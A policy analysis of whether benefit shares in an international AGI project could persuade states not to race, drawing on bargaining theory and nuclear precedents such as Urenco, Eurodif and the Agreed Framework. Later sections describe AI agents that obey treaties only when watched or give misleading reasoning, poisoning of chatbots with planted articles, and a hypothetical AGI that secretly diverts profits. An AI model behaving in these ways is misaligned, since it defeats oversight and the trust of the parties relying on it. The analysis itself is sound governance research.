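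Sharing know-how is the obvious remedy, but it suits AI less well than it suits Stafford and Trager's model. They assume that a leader can share ordinary discoveries and keep back the decisive one. In AI the two are hard to separate, because better coding assistants also speed up AI research. Their favourable case also requires the decisive discovery to be a long way off. If AGI is only a year or two away, the two sides will have few rounds of sharing in which to punish each other, and the leader can end the arrangement by winning the race.

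The results on cheating are more encouraging. In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret, although an accident would reveal this. It still has no reason to cheat in some cases, such as when accidents are very damaging or the breakthrough is many periods away. In another extension, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the two agree on a fixed timetable for sharing them. This can work, but it can also fail through bad luck, because a leader that has discovered nothing for a while may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is breaking its promise.

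### The argument that racing defeats itself

A state might also decide that racing is a mistake even if nobody offers it anything to stop. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this case for the United States. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than AGI. It bases its argument on two assumptions that are usually used to justify racing. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

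If both are true, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this danger only if the project stayed secret, the rival did not understand what was happening, or the rival thought it could win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy unlikely at the scale required. The other two conditions either contradict the reasons for racing or mean that victory is far from certain.

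Even if the project survives, losing control of a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would put its owner in mortal danger. To give a decisive advantage, the system's abilities would have to grow extremely fast, and theory suggests that control is hardest during such growth. If the owner did keep control, the few people in charge would gain the same kind of power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think American democracy would be unlikely to survive this.

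Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that states face a trust dilemma rather than the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is each state's favourite outcome, and a state races only because it expects the other to.

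Whether racing alone is better than cooperating depends on how dangerous it is. If a lone racer has a probability d of ending up with 0 instead of 4, its expected payoff is 4(1 − d). When d is above 25%, this is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the payoffs beyond their ranking, so 25% isn't a real threshold. But a government that believes the risk is small still faces a prisoner's dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman must convince it of the danger before their argument can work.

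The main objection is that a government may push ahead in AI without believing it will gain a decisive advantage. It may just want revenue or better weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, but in 2026 that distinction is hard to maintain because the companies that sell the best commercial models are also the closest to AGI. The verified agreement they propose, not to build superintelligence, has the same difficulty because it relies on their expectation that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy.

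Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also oppose racing but concede that it may be warranted if a rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence its rival's choice. Their concession leaves a role for benefit shares that Katzke and Futerman's argument does not, because a state that offers a share is trying to change that choice. In other respects, *The Manhattan Trap* supports a general halt better than it supports a coalition project. If nine allies tried to build superintelligence without China, Beijing would have nearly as much reason for alarm as if the United States tried alone.

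### The United States

Forethought thinks partners would bring the United States more than money and chips, because some of the best American researchers might agree to join an international project but refuse to work on a purely national one or put up with the security it would need. It expects cost-sharing to matter most if American leaders think AI is about as important as electricity. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they would pay much more themselves, but they would also have more to fear from what excluded countries might do.

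America's best alternative is to carry on as it is, with private companies in the lead and export controls to slow China. That appeals to a government that sees little danger in racing, and the Trump administration often talks as if it sees little. In June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to see AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than mainly through restriction (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's position.

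The US position is not entirely settled. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration that wants other countries to follow its lead on AI but is divided at home. Trump and Xi also agreed in September to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and the White House promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

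After the two presidents met in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But in the same interview, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement restricts how the two countries' armed forces use AI, but not which models either country trains.

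The United States opposes new oversight bodies but could still accept a project that it would control. In his speech, Helberg favoured partnerships among free-market economies, and a coalition like Forethought's could start as one. Washington would find it harder to accept the ban on frontier training outside the project, because the ban would apply to American companies first.

In the two-state model, an American government that sees almost no risk and thinks China has a 10% chance of winning would give up at most 10% of the value of AGI. Forethought's draft reserves 10% of the equity for states in good standing, but China would get only a small part of that.

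### China

China's main reason to take a share would be fear of losing a race and facing a rival with a decisive advantage. The strength of that reason depends on how far behind China is, and estimates of that gap vary widely depending on the measure used.

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. It has received about seven times as much capacity since 2022, according to Epoch AI, and Abecassis and colleagues put the ratio at nearly five to one in October 2025. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are "probably many years behind". Counts by location may understate what China can use, though, because Chinese companies also rent capacity abroad. The US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict those rentals as well, AsiaOne reports.

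The gap between finished models is much smaller. In early December, the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the first American model to reach the same score. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how long states could rely on a treaty, starts the follower six months behind. It also separates two measures that people often confuse: the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still stay ahead. A follower with a seventh of the chips might need much longer than three months to make three months of American progress, though it can copy methods that the leader had to invent.

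Under the crude assumption that each country's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power, China's would be between 12% and 18%. With the same 10% risk of disaster, China would want a share worth about 11% to 16% of AGI. The payout formula in Forethought's draft would give it 0.87% of the profits, which beats racing only if China thinks it has less than a 1% chance of winning. The promise not to violate its sovereignty would have to make up nearly all of the difference.

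The gaps in chips and models could also prevent a deal by making each side optimistic. American officials can conclude from the chip gap that China is too far behind to be worth offering a share, while Chinese officials can conclude from the model gap that they are too close to give up. In Stafford and Trager's terms, the leader would think the gap too large for a deal, and the laggard would think it too small.

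China's best alternative is its own programme, and it seems to be protecting that option. The most advanced American chip it can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent says China has ordered few while it tries to build its own supply. A country that intended to rely on someone else's AGI would have less reason to turn down the better chips.

China also proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its purpose as promoting international cooperation and governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according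 to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

WAICO's published aims do not include building AGI together, and China has not offered to limit its own training runs through it. The training places are a small benefit share without that restraint. Still, China seems more open to international rules than the United States is. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose oversight within the UN framework. Forethought's plan avoids that kind of institution, and China would find it much harder to join a coalition in which the United States held 52% of the votes.

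### States that supply the chips

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany have almost no chance of winning a race, so by the two-state model they should accept almost any share. Their position is stronger than that suggests because they can change others' chances of winning. If they could cut the leader's chance from 80% to 60% by withholding equipment, racing would be worth 0.54 to the leader instead of 0.72, and the leader should be willing to give up as much as 0.18 to prevent that. Under Forethought's draft, these four states and the other four small founders would buy 15% of the equity in total.

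These states have reason to join because doing so would turn their temporary leverage into votes and equity while the United States and China still need them. Forethought suggests that they could also threaten to supply China instead, to forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects, or to buy large numbers of chips and use them only in an international project. Forethought compares a project run by these states to Airbus, the European aircraft maker that grew into a rival to Boeing.

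The suppliers' best alternative to accepting a share is to continue selling. A race is good business for companies that make chips and the machines that print them, since every competitor has to buy more. A successful agreement would remove some of those customers. Forethought responds that the joint project would order so many chips that the suppliers would not lose overall. This is plausible while the project is building larger training runs, but less so if it uses its lead to pause.

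These four governments do not act as a group. Only Germany and the Netherlands are helping to set up EFAI, and Japan did not sign the September call for testing that the Dutch government published. None has publicly made its chip exports conditional on a share of AGI. Washington is encouraging a different arrangement. Helberg argued in June that countries should contribute to new breakthroughs instead of trying to build every layer of the supply chain at home. For a country like the Netherlands, this would mean continuing to supply an essential part of the system without owning any of the AI that depends on it.

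### Middle powers

Most other countries with some AI industry, such as India, Brazil, Canada and Indonesia, can neither win the race nor stop it. They have the most to gain from a share relative to what they would give up, but their restraint is worth the least to others. If such a country had a 1% chance of winning and its entry raised the risk of disaster by half a percentage point, both sides would gain from a share of between about 1.0% and 1.5% of the value of AGI. If its chance were smaller and its entry added no danger, that range would shrink to almost nothing. Leading states might still pay for reasons of fairness or diplomacy, but in the model they have no reason to pay for restraint.

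These countries could form a joint project of their own, which could increase both their chance of winning and the danger of the race. They could then demand a larger share in return for not racing. This is a risky way to bargain, because they would first have to become a credible competitor and might then prefer to keep racing.

For states offered a share, the best alternative for now is to use open models and accept help from both superpowers. Indonesia, Brazil and Pakistan have joined the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and Kazakhstan's president thinks it could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told a conference in Shanghai that every nation needed a seat at the table.

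A government can accept all of these offers at once, because none of them requires it to give up frontier training. A treaty that did require this would have to offer middle powers noticeably more than they already get without making that commitment. A modest increase would be enough for most of them, since they have no frontier programme to close. The treaty would have to offer more to India, which has a large market and enough engineers to make a later attempt at frontier training believable.

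## Whether the share would still be paid after AGI is built

Offers of a benefit share face what political scientists call a commitment problem. A state that accepts one stops frontier training at once, but most of the share is due after the project has built AGI. By then the project's owners may be too strong for anyone to hold them to their promise. The state can foresee this, so it may refuse a generous offer even if the owners intend to pay.

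Forethought's draft treaty requires a non-member to stay under the training limit from the start, but the largest profits and any newly valuable resources would arrive only if the project succeeds. Governments also have reason to worry that the share would not be paid, given the order that cut off foreign access to Mythos. The most doubtful premise in the case for expecting non-payment is that AGI would make its owners strong enough to stop paying.

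### Bargaining when power shifts

War harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. One answer is that nobody can force a state to keep a bargain once it has grown stronger. A rising state would like to promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but it will later have good reason to break that promise. Its rival may therefore attack before the rising state grows too strong. In Fearon's account, the rival may do so even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

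Commitment problems can arise even if both sides understand each other perfectly. Before 1914, for example, Russia might have gained by promising not to push Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans as the Russian army grew. Fearon argues that such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this argument to superintelligence and treats commitment problems as a larger source of danger than secrecy about each side's strength.

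A state that closes its AI programme in exchange for a benefit share also gives up bargaining power, since the programme is the reason others were willing to pay. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when it refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how much a rising state can credibly promise. It will not keep paying if it could do better by fighting. If w is its chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that fighting would destroy, then fighting is worth w(1 − d) to it, and the most it will leave to the other side is

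1 − w(1 − d)

In the two-state model, the leader had an 80% chance of winning and racing destroyed a tenth of the value on average, so the laggard needed a share of more than 18% to stay out of the race. The table applies Powell's formula to a later confrontation over payment.

| Owner's chance of prevailing | Value the confrontation would destroy | Largest share the owner would keep paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
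| 80% | 10% | 28% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The laggard still needs 18% because it compares the offer with what it could get by racing now. Once AGI raises the owner's chance of prevailing above about 91%, the owner cannot credibly promise a later payment large enough for the laggard. Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides gain from agreeing.

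Raising the promised share may not make the offer more attractive to the laggard, because a larger promise gives the owner more reason to default. Suppose the owner is certain to prevail and would lose 10% of the value by defaulting. It would gain nothing by defaulting on a promise of 10%, but would gain 18% by defaulting on a promise of 28%. Raising the offer from 20% to 28% does reduce how confident the laggard needs to be that it will be paid, from 90% to 64%. But if the owner's stronger incentive to default cuts the laggard's confidence from 90% to below 64%, the higher offer is worth less to the laggard than the lower one.

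An immensely rich owner might pay anyway, since it would hardly miss a tenth of its wealth. Voters and courts might also insist on payment. Powell's formula leaves them out because it treats each state as a single calculating actor. These are reasonable grounds for hope that the share would be paid, but they are weaker for the promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, because keeping that promise could mean leaving a rival free to build its own AGI.

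### How strong the owners might become

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. The project's board would decide what principles the AGI follows, and so would control the AGI and the systems built later. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. It would give some of this power back, for instance by publishing the model, only if it chose to.

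Forethought calls these possibilities speculative. They depend on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers.

If progress were slow, or competitors soon caught up, states outside the project would keep some leverage over its owners. The owners would still need customers and chips, and a state they cheated could resume training its own models. The owners would also have time to pay much of the share while those states could still retaliate. The small gap between open and closed models in December 2026 is some evidence that competitors would catch up soon. But a successful bargain would probably widen the gap, because it would stop most of the competitors that keep it small.

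Joint ownership could make it harder for states outside the project to secure their share. Forethought thinks other countries might restrain a single leading country, and even obtain the model weights, by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmakers need. These threats would be weaker against a consortium, which would have more military power and fewer potential adversaries, and might include the whole chip supply chain. An arrangement that protects a member such as the Netherlands from the United States could therefore leave an outsider such as Indonesia with less bargaining power.

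Forethought is mainly trying to prevent an autocracy. It measures moral diversity by the number of people represented, and calculates that going from one ruler to a hundred million people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only one. But most of the people left out live in countries that the plan asks not to race. Forethought recommends giving those countries major benefits and "credible reassurances" about their sovereignty, but it doesn't explain what would make them credible.

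### Locks held by the founders

A safeguard can give the owners more to lose by defaulting, or it can limit how far power shifts in their favour. Most proposed safeguards protect the project's members from each other.

| Safeguard | Whom it mainly protects | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypted weights split among founders | The other founders, against the US | Someone copies the weights while they are in use |
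| Kill switches | The other founders, against the US | The host country disconnects them |
| Datacenters abroad | The founders that host them | The US can manage with its own half |
| Control of chip supply | The founders that make the equipment | Existing chips last long enough |
| Equity | Members, and non-members on paper | The project never pays out its profits |
| Early or continuous payment | Non-members | The payments stop |
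| Technology transfer | Non-members | The project keeps back the decisive advance |
| Interim treaty | Members | Talks begin after power has shifted |
| Treaty-following AI | Anyone the treaty names | The owners amend the treaty or train another model |

Forethought would encrypt the model weights and give each of the nine founders a part, so that only six or more together could decrypt them. It adds "if technically feasible" and does not name a method. The standard method, secret sharing, hides the decryption key in a mathematical curve that any six points determine and gives each founder one point. Any six founders can combine their points to recover the key, while five learn nothing about it. If the founders lost four of the nine points, nobody could recover the key.

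Splitting the weights would stop the United States from taking the stored file and using it alone. It does less to protect a model in use, because chips normally work on decrypted weights, and training changes those weights constantly. Whoever runs the datacenter might copy them then, unless the hardware itself prevents it. The contractor, probably an American company, would also still know how to produce the weights, and might be able to repeat a training run of 10^27 FLOP within weeks.

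Washington might also dislike that the rule would let any six of its allies unlock the model without the United States. They could also join the United States in using the model against an outsider.

Forethought wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches, in case the United States seizes the datacenters after creating AGI. If using a switch would destroy half of the project's value, even an owner certain to win any conflict could credibly promise up to half, because it would lose that much by refusing to pay. But a founder that shut the project down would lose its own share, so it might hesitate. The host country could also disconnect the switch, or copy the model to another site before breaking the agreement. Switches would also give attackers a target.

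Forethought's summary of its plan includes both devices, but the draft treaty mentions neither. Neither is described in enough engineering detail for a government to rely on it.

The draft treaty places half of the project's computing capacity in founding countries other than the United States. If the United States defected, those countries could seize the machines and, with six parts of the key, keep running the model. This would give them a working project of their own, which is a stronger threat than shutting everything down. But the United States would still have the other half of the capacity, as well as its private datacenters, and might not need the half it lost.

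Founders that supply chipmaking equipment could also stop selling it to a defector. This would take a long time to have an effect, because existing chips keep working for years, and AGI might find ways to replace the missing equipment. It would therefore work better against a slow betrayal than against one that takes a few months. If Taiwan stayed out of the project, it would be the only outsider with similar leverage over the chip supply, but it would be reluctant to use it because it relies on the United States for its defence.

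### Equity, early payments and technology

Equity gives states in good standing a written claim to profits but sets no date for payment. Dividends are not on Forethought's list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently withhold them with its own votes alone, without breaking the treaty.

The formula for dividing profits also has a gap, because half of the pool for states in good standing depends on population figures that the draft does not fix. Forethought warns that after AGI a country might multiply its population by creating digital citizens, and it wants fixed voting weights for that reason. Members seem to share in this pool too, so a member with AGI could claim most of the population-based half that way.

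Profits might also be diverted before anyone counted them. In an example from *Law-Following AI 3*, two companies agree to split the profits from AGI, but one company has an AGI whose goal is to enrich that company's shareholders. The AGI creates another agent that secretly earns money and mails cheques to the shareholders. The money never passes through the company, so the partner has great difficulty claiming any of it. The AGI might also corrupt the legal process. An outside government would face the same difficulties, and no court would have authority over the project's owners.

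A later default can't take back money that a state has already received. But a share can consist mainly of early payments only if much of the project's value arrives early. Suppose the owner can credibly promise only 10% of the value produced after AGI, and the laggard needs 18% of the total. Even if the laggard receives half of the value produced before AGI, a fifth of the project's total value must arrive before AGI for the laggard to get 18%. If AGI transforms the economy, the fraction that arrives before it would probably be far smaller.

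Stafford and Trager identify a weakness that applies to spreading payments over time: the payer has less reason to continue as the gap grows. States usually keep up a series of exchanges because they want the next one. Fearon describes an exception in which two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to be neighbours, neither can count on punishing a betrayal, because the victim will be dead. A state facing a rival with a decisive advantage would be in much the same position.

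Technology transfer is more promising because it reduces the shift in power. Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by giving away some of its new strength, since this may prevent an attack. The European powers did something similar under "compensation", a practice in which a state that won territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too. An AGI project could give outsiders chips, model weights or defensive systems as it grew stronger. A copy of a good model on a state's own machines would be excellent security, but the project would be reluctant to provide one.

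The size of each transfer also matters. In a model that Powell analyses, states can trade territory without war as long as each small concession changes their strength only slightly. Territory that suddenly changes the military balance, such as a mountain pass, can make agreement impossible. If fighting destroys a tenth of the value, war is certain only if a piece of territory shifts the chance of victory by at least 11 percentage points.

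A model that can automate AI research seems likely to give whoever receives it a strategic advantage, not just more wealth. The project might therefore do better to release older technology in regular stages than to promise one large transfer. Stafford and Trager suggest a simple version, in which the leader hands over all its research up to a certain date. Staged releases still leave the most important problem, which is that a project no longer needs to make the next transfer once it has made the decisive advance.

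### A treaty with an end date

Forethought made its treaty temporary because people should be able to design better institutions with more thought and AGI's help. This sensibly avoids making bad rules permanent, but the deadline for replacing the treaty, up to five years after AGI, could fall when outsiders are weakest. Intelsat's renegotiation is a weak precedent because the United States had expected its lead in satellites to shrink.

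Non-members apparently have no seat in the talks. The smaller founders would be in a better position because they have votes, kill switches and parts of the key. But even they would need to know what happens if the talks fail, which the draft doesn't specify. If the old terms continue, the member that benefits most from them can wait, and if the treaty lapses, each country keeps whatever is on its territory.

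It would be better to negotiate before the balance of power changes. MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes an international convention around the start of an intelligence explosion, before the imbalances between countries become irreversible. Countries that verifiably paused AI development could send delegates to draft treaties on subjects such as AI proliferation and newly available resources. States that held back would then have a say in the terms, which would improve on Forethought's draft for non-members. But someone would still have to enforce the treaties after AGI is built.

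### AI systems that obey the treaty

Even if a project's owners cannot bind themselves to pay the share, they might be able to bind their AI systems to honour the agreement. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose agents that follow a government's instructions except where these would break a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant clauses, compare possible readings and consult the rulings of the treaty's tribunal, if it has one. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse to act if the chance was too high. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise that states lagging in AI may expect the leader to go back on promises to share benefits, but they think treaty-following agents could make such promises nearly irrevocable.

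The idea fits the promise about sovereignty especially well. If AI did most of an army's work, a government would struggle to attack a country that its AI agents refused to attack. The idea fits payments less well, because the owners can default by doing nothing. Maas and Olasunkanmi also envisage treaties that compel agents to act, but to guarantee a benefit share, those agents would need authority to send the project's money abroad over the owners' objections.

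An agent that obeyed the treaty would presumably obey its amendments too. Under Forethought's draft, two-thirds of the vote can amend the treaty or change the limits on the AI's principles, such as the rule that the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. That rule would protect the allies from the United States, but it would not stop the members from acting together against a non-member. Such a state would need a clause that nobody could change without its consent, and agents that treated any change made without that consent as invalid.

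The reliability of AI agents meant to follow the treaty is harder to establish than their legal skill, which is probably not the main obstacle. When researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading contest in international law, judges gave the arguments average to superior scores but found their substantive analysis weaker. An agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision, and the agent may obey the treaty only when its inputs suggest it is being monitored. It may also interpret the treaty in its own government's favor. Maas and Olasunkanmi judged existing agents too brittle for direct use and wrote mainly about more capable successors.

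A government could also try to corrupt the evidence that AI agents use to interpret a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a network of websites that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. Agents that consulted only authenticated documents would be harder to mislead.

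Outsiders would also have to check that the project was using the approved agents, that no hidden datacenter was running others, and that each new model obeyed the same treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest comparing a model's weights with the approved version and randomly auditing its legal judgements. *Law-Following AI 3* suggests using a neutral inspector, and barring each side from using AI in a dispute unless the other has equal access to it. These measures are useful before AGI is built, but afterwards they would work only if the owners kept admitting inspectors they were strong enough to turn away.

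### What a non-member could hold as security

Members of the project could back their promise to pay by depositing money or other assets in a non-member's territory, which the non-member could keep if they defaulted. The deposit would have to be worth at least as much as the members would save by defaulting. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit, all states in good standing would share $100 billion a year. At an interest rate of 5%, the right to that sum every year forever is worth $2 trillion. If profits grew tenfold, the deposit would have to reach $20 trillion. No government is likely to hand over that much before AGI exists.

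Non-members could also hold part of the key to the weights. Unlocking them might require consent from six founders and two of the three trustees chosen by states in good standing. The trustees could then refuse to unlock a new model until the project had paid, although they could not stop one already running. This seems to be the most useful change the founders could make to the existing design. But China would presumably want influence over a trustee, and Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power.

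The smaller founders might defend non-members, because if the United States could cheat non-members, it might cheat its allies next. But the smaller founders would also profit if the project kept the non-members' 10% for its members, so non-members could not count on them.

A state's most dependable security is what it holds itself, such as chips, researchers and a recent open model on its own machines. A vote in someone else's organisation cannot take these away, but they lose value as the project advances. Letting states in good standing buy newer chips would slow this decline. Forethought's draft reserves that right for members, so non-members, the states most exposed to a broken promise, would lose their security fastest.

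A state could also threaten to retaliate if its share were not paid. Fearon observes that a declining state would keep its bargaining power if it could commit to fighting later instead of accepting worse terms. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, which might deter an invasion as long as AGI had not made them useless, but few owners would believe a threat of nuclear war over an unpaid share. A threat to disable the project's datacenters would be more believable if the state could still reach them.

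## Nuclear cases in which states were offered supplies or shares for restraint

Nuclear diplomacy is the closest thing to a test of whether promises to share benefits in return for restraint hold. Since the 1960s, governments have offered other states reactors, fuel, money and shares in enrichment plants while asking them to give up the means to make a bomb. Nuclear technology is not as powerful as AGI might be, but these cases show what states did when they had to decide whether to trust a supplier.

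A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3% to 5%, and a bomb usually about 90%. The same centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones, can produce both. For each atom of uranium-235, natural uranium has about 140 heavier atoms, reactor fuel at 4% has 24, and uranium at 60% has fewer than one. Making reactor fuel therefore removes more than 80% of the heavier atoms that a state would have to remove for a bomb, and reaching 60% removes more than 99%. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state can extract it from the used fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing.

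### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the largest bargain of this kind. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. Every other member promises not to acquire them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The five nuclear powers also promise to negotiate on disarmament. Almost every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

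Suppliers have since provided reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries. But Article IV sets no quantity or price, so suppliers decide what to sell and to whom. Forethought's draft treaty is about as vague. It lets states in good standing buy access to whichever models the project has opened up.

Critics have long argued that civilian nuclear aid spreads the skills needed for weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they faced military threats. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely than other countries to seek or acquire weapons.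 He argued that a power programme gives a state more skill but also makes secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more damaging.

These findings may be compatible, because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of civilian cooperation while Miller looked at power programmes, which often depend on foreign suppliers for years. If so, continuing dependence restrains a state better than a one-time gift of knowledge. For AI, that favours selling access to a hosted model over training another country's engineers, although recipients also fear dependence.

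Suppliers worry more about enrichment plants than about reactors. *Addressing proliferation challenges from spread enrichment capability*, a paper published by the Australian government, argues that the uncontrolled spread of enrichment plants would undermine confidence in states' intentions even if every plant was ostensibly civil. The NPT does not mention enrichment. Iran reads Article IV as including a right to enrich, which American governments have generally disputed. A jointly owned plant is one way around the disagreement, and European governments tried two versions in the 1970s.

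### Urenco and Eurodif

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to create Urenco, which still enriches uranium with centrifuges. The three governments oversee the company together under a treaty, and all of them had access to the technology. A share in Urenco gave West Germany and the Netherlands a secure supply of fuel while they went without nuclear weapons, though nobody paid them to do so.

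Urenco's technology leaked through a supplier. In 1972 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Two years later he helped translate German documents about a new centrifuge at Urenco's site in Almelo. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan used these to build its enrichment programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

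Khan's network also sold the technology abroad. Iran bought centrifuge designs and samples from the network in 1987, according to Iran Watch's *Nuclear Policy of Iran*. In 1994 it received drawings of a more advanced centrifuge, according to BASIC's *The IAEA and Iran* (2018). Forethought's AGI project would hire companies that have their own subcontractors, so guarding the main datacenters would not be enough to prevent a similar theft.

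Eurodif kept its technology more secure but gave its foreign partners less protection. Its partners were Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain, but the plant was in France and ran under French law, and only the French had access to the enrichment technology. The Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* describes Iran's role. In 1974 the Shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. After the 1979 revolution, the new government lost interest in nuclear power, cancelled the agreement and stopped paying.

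Iran later changed its mind and asked for the fuel. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990, although Iran still held an indirect share in Eurodif. The company never delivered any fuel to Iran. A settlement at the end of 1991 gave Iran $1.6 billion for its loan and interest. That was 60% more than Iran had lent, but American consumer prices had risen by about 175% over the same period.

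Iranian officials cite Eurodif as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable, although Iran cancelled first. Iran eventually obtained money through its legal claims but never received fuel, and it had no enrichment plant at the time that it could use to pressure France. A state in good standing with an AGI project could likewise win a dispute over its dividends years after it had lost access to the models. MERIP's *The US and the Iranian Nuclear Impasse* (2006) describes another refusal from the same period, when the German company that the Shah had hired to build reactors at Bushehr rejected Iran's request for talks.

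### Reactors and oil for North Korea

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 traded supplies for restraint more directly. North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, two larger reactors under construction and a partly built reprocessing plant. President Clinton had considered bombing Yongbyon that year, but Pentagon planners expected as many as a million casualties in a second Korean war, according to the Washington Examiner's *History lesson*. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2014) show that Defense Secretary William Perry wanted a strong military deterrent to back up the talks.

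The two governments arranged their concessions in stages. The table follows the text of the IAEA's *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994).

| When | The United States and its partners | North Korea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within a month | | Freeze the reactors and related plants, with inspectors watching |
| Within three months | Begin oil deliveries and ease trade | Ease trade |
| Until the first new reactor works | Supply oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year | Maintain the freeze and leave used fuel unreprocessed |
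| Before key parts of the new reactors arrive | Complete a significant portion of the project | Comply fully with inspectors, including on its past plutonium |
| By a target date of 2003 | Finish two reactors with about 2,000 megawatts of capacity | Finish dismantling the old ones when the new ones are complete |

In March 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to deliver the oil and reactors Washington had promised. The promise depended on funding from three legislatures, and money was a recurring problem. KEDO had delivered 1.9 million tons of oil by July 1999, according to the GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999). But at a 1998 US Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 105-652*), a senator complained that KEDO had delivered only 152,000 tons so far that year and could buy little more because it was $47 million in debt.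 The two reactors were supposed to cost about $4 billion, and South Korea and Japan were to pay most of it. By April 1997 those two countries had contributed about $38 million to KEDO for all purposes, the GAO (1997) found.

The freeze worked while it lasted. *Review of United States Policy Toward North Korea* (Perry, 1999) confirmed that Yongbyon had stopped producing plutonium and judged that North Korea could otherwise have made enough for a significant number of weapons. Perry wanted to keep the agreement but opposed buying further concessions with cash. North Korea offered to stop exporting missiles if the United States replaced the lost income, but Perry's team rejected the idea because it would encourage more blackmail from North Korea and others. The same objection applies to paying states according to their ability to race for AGI.

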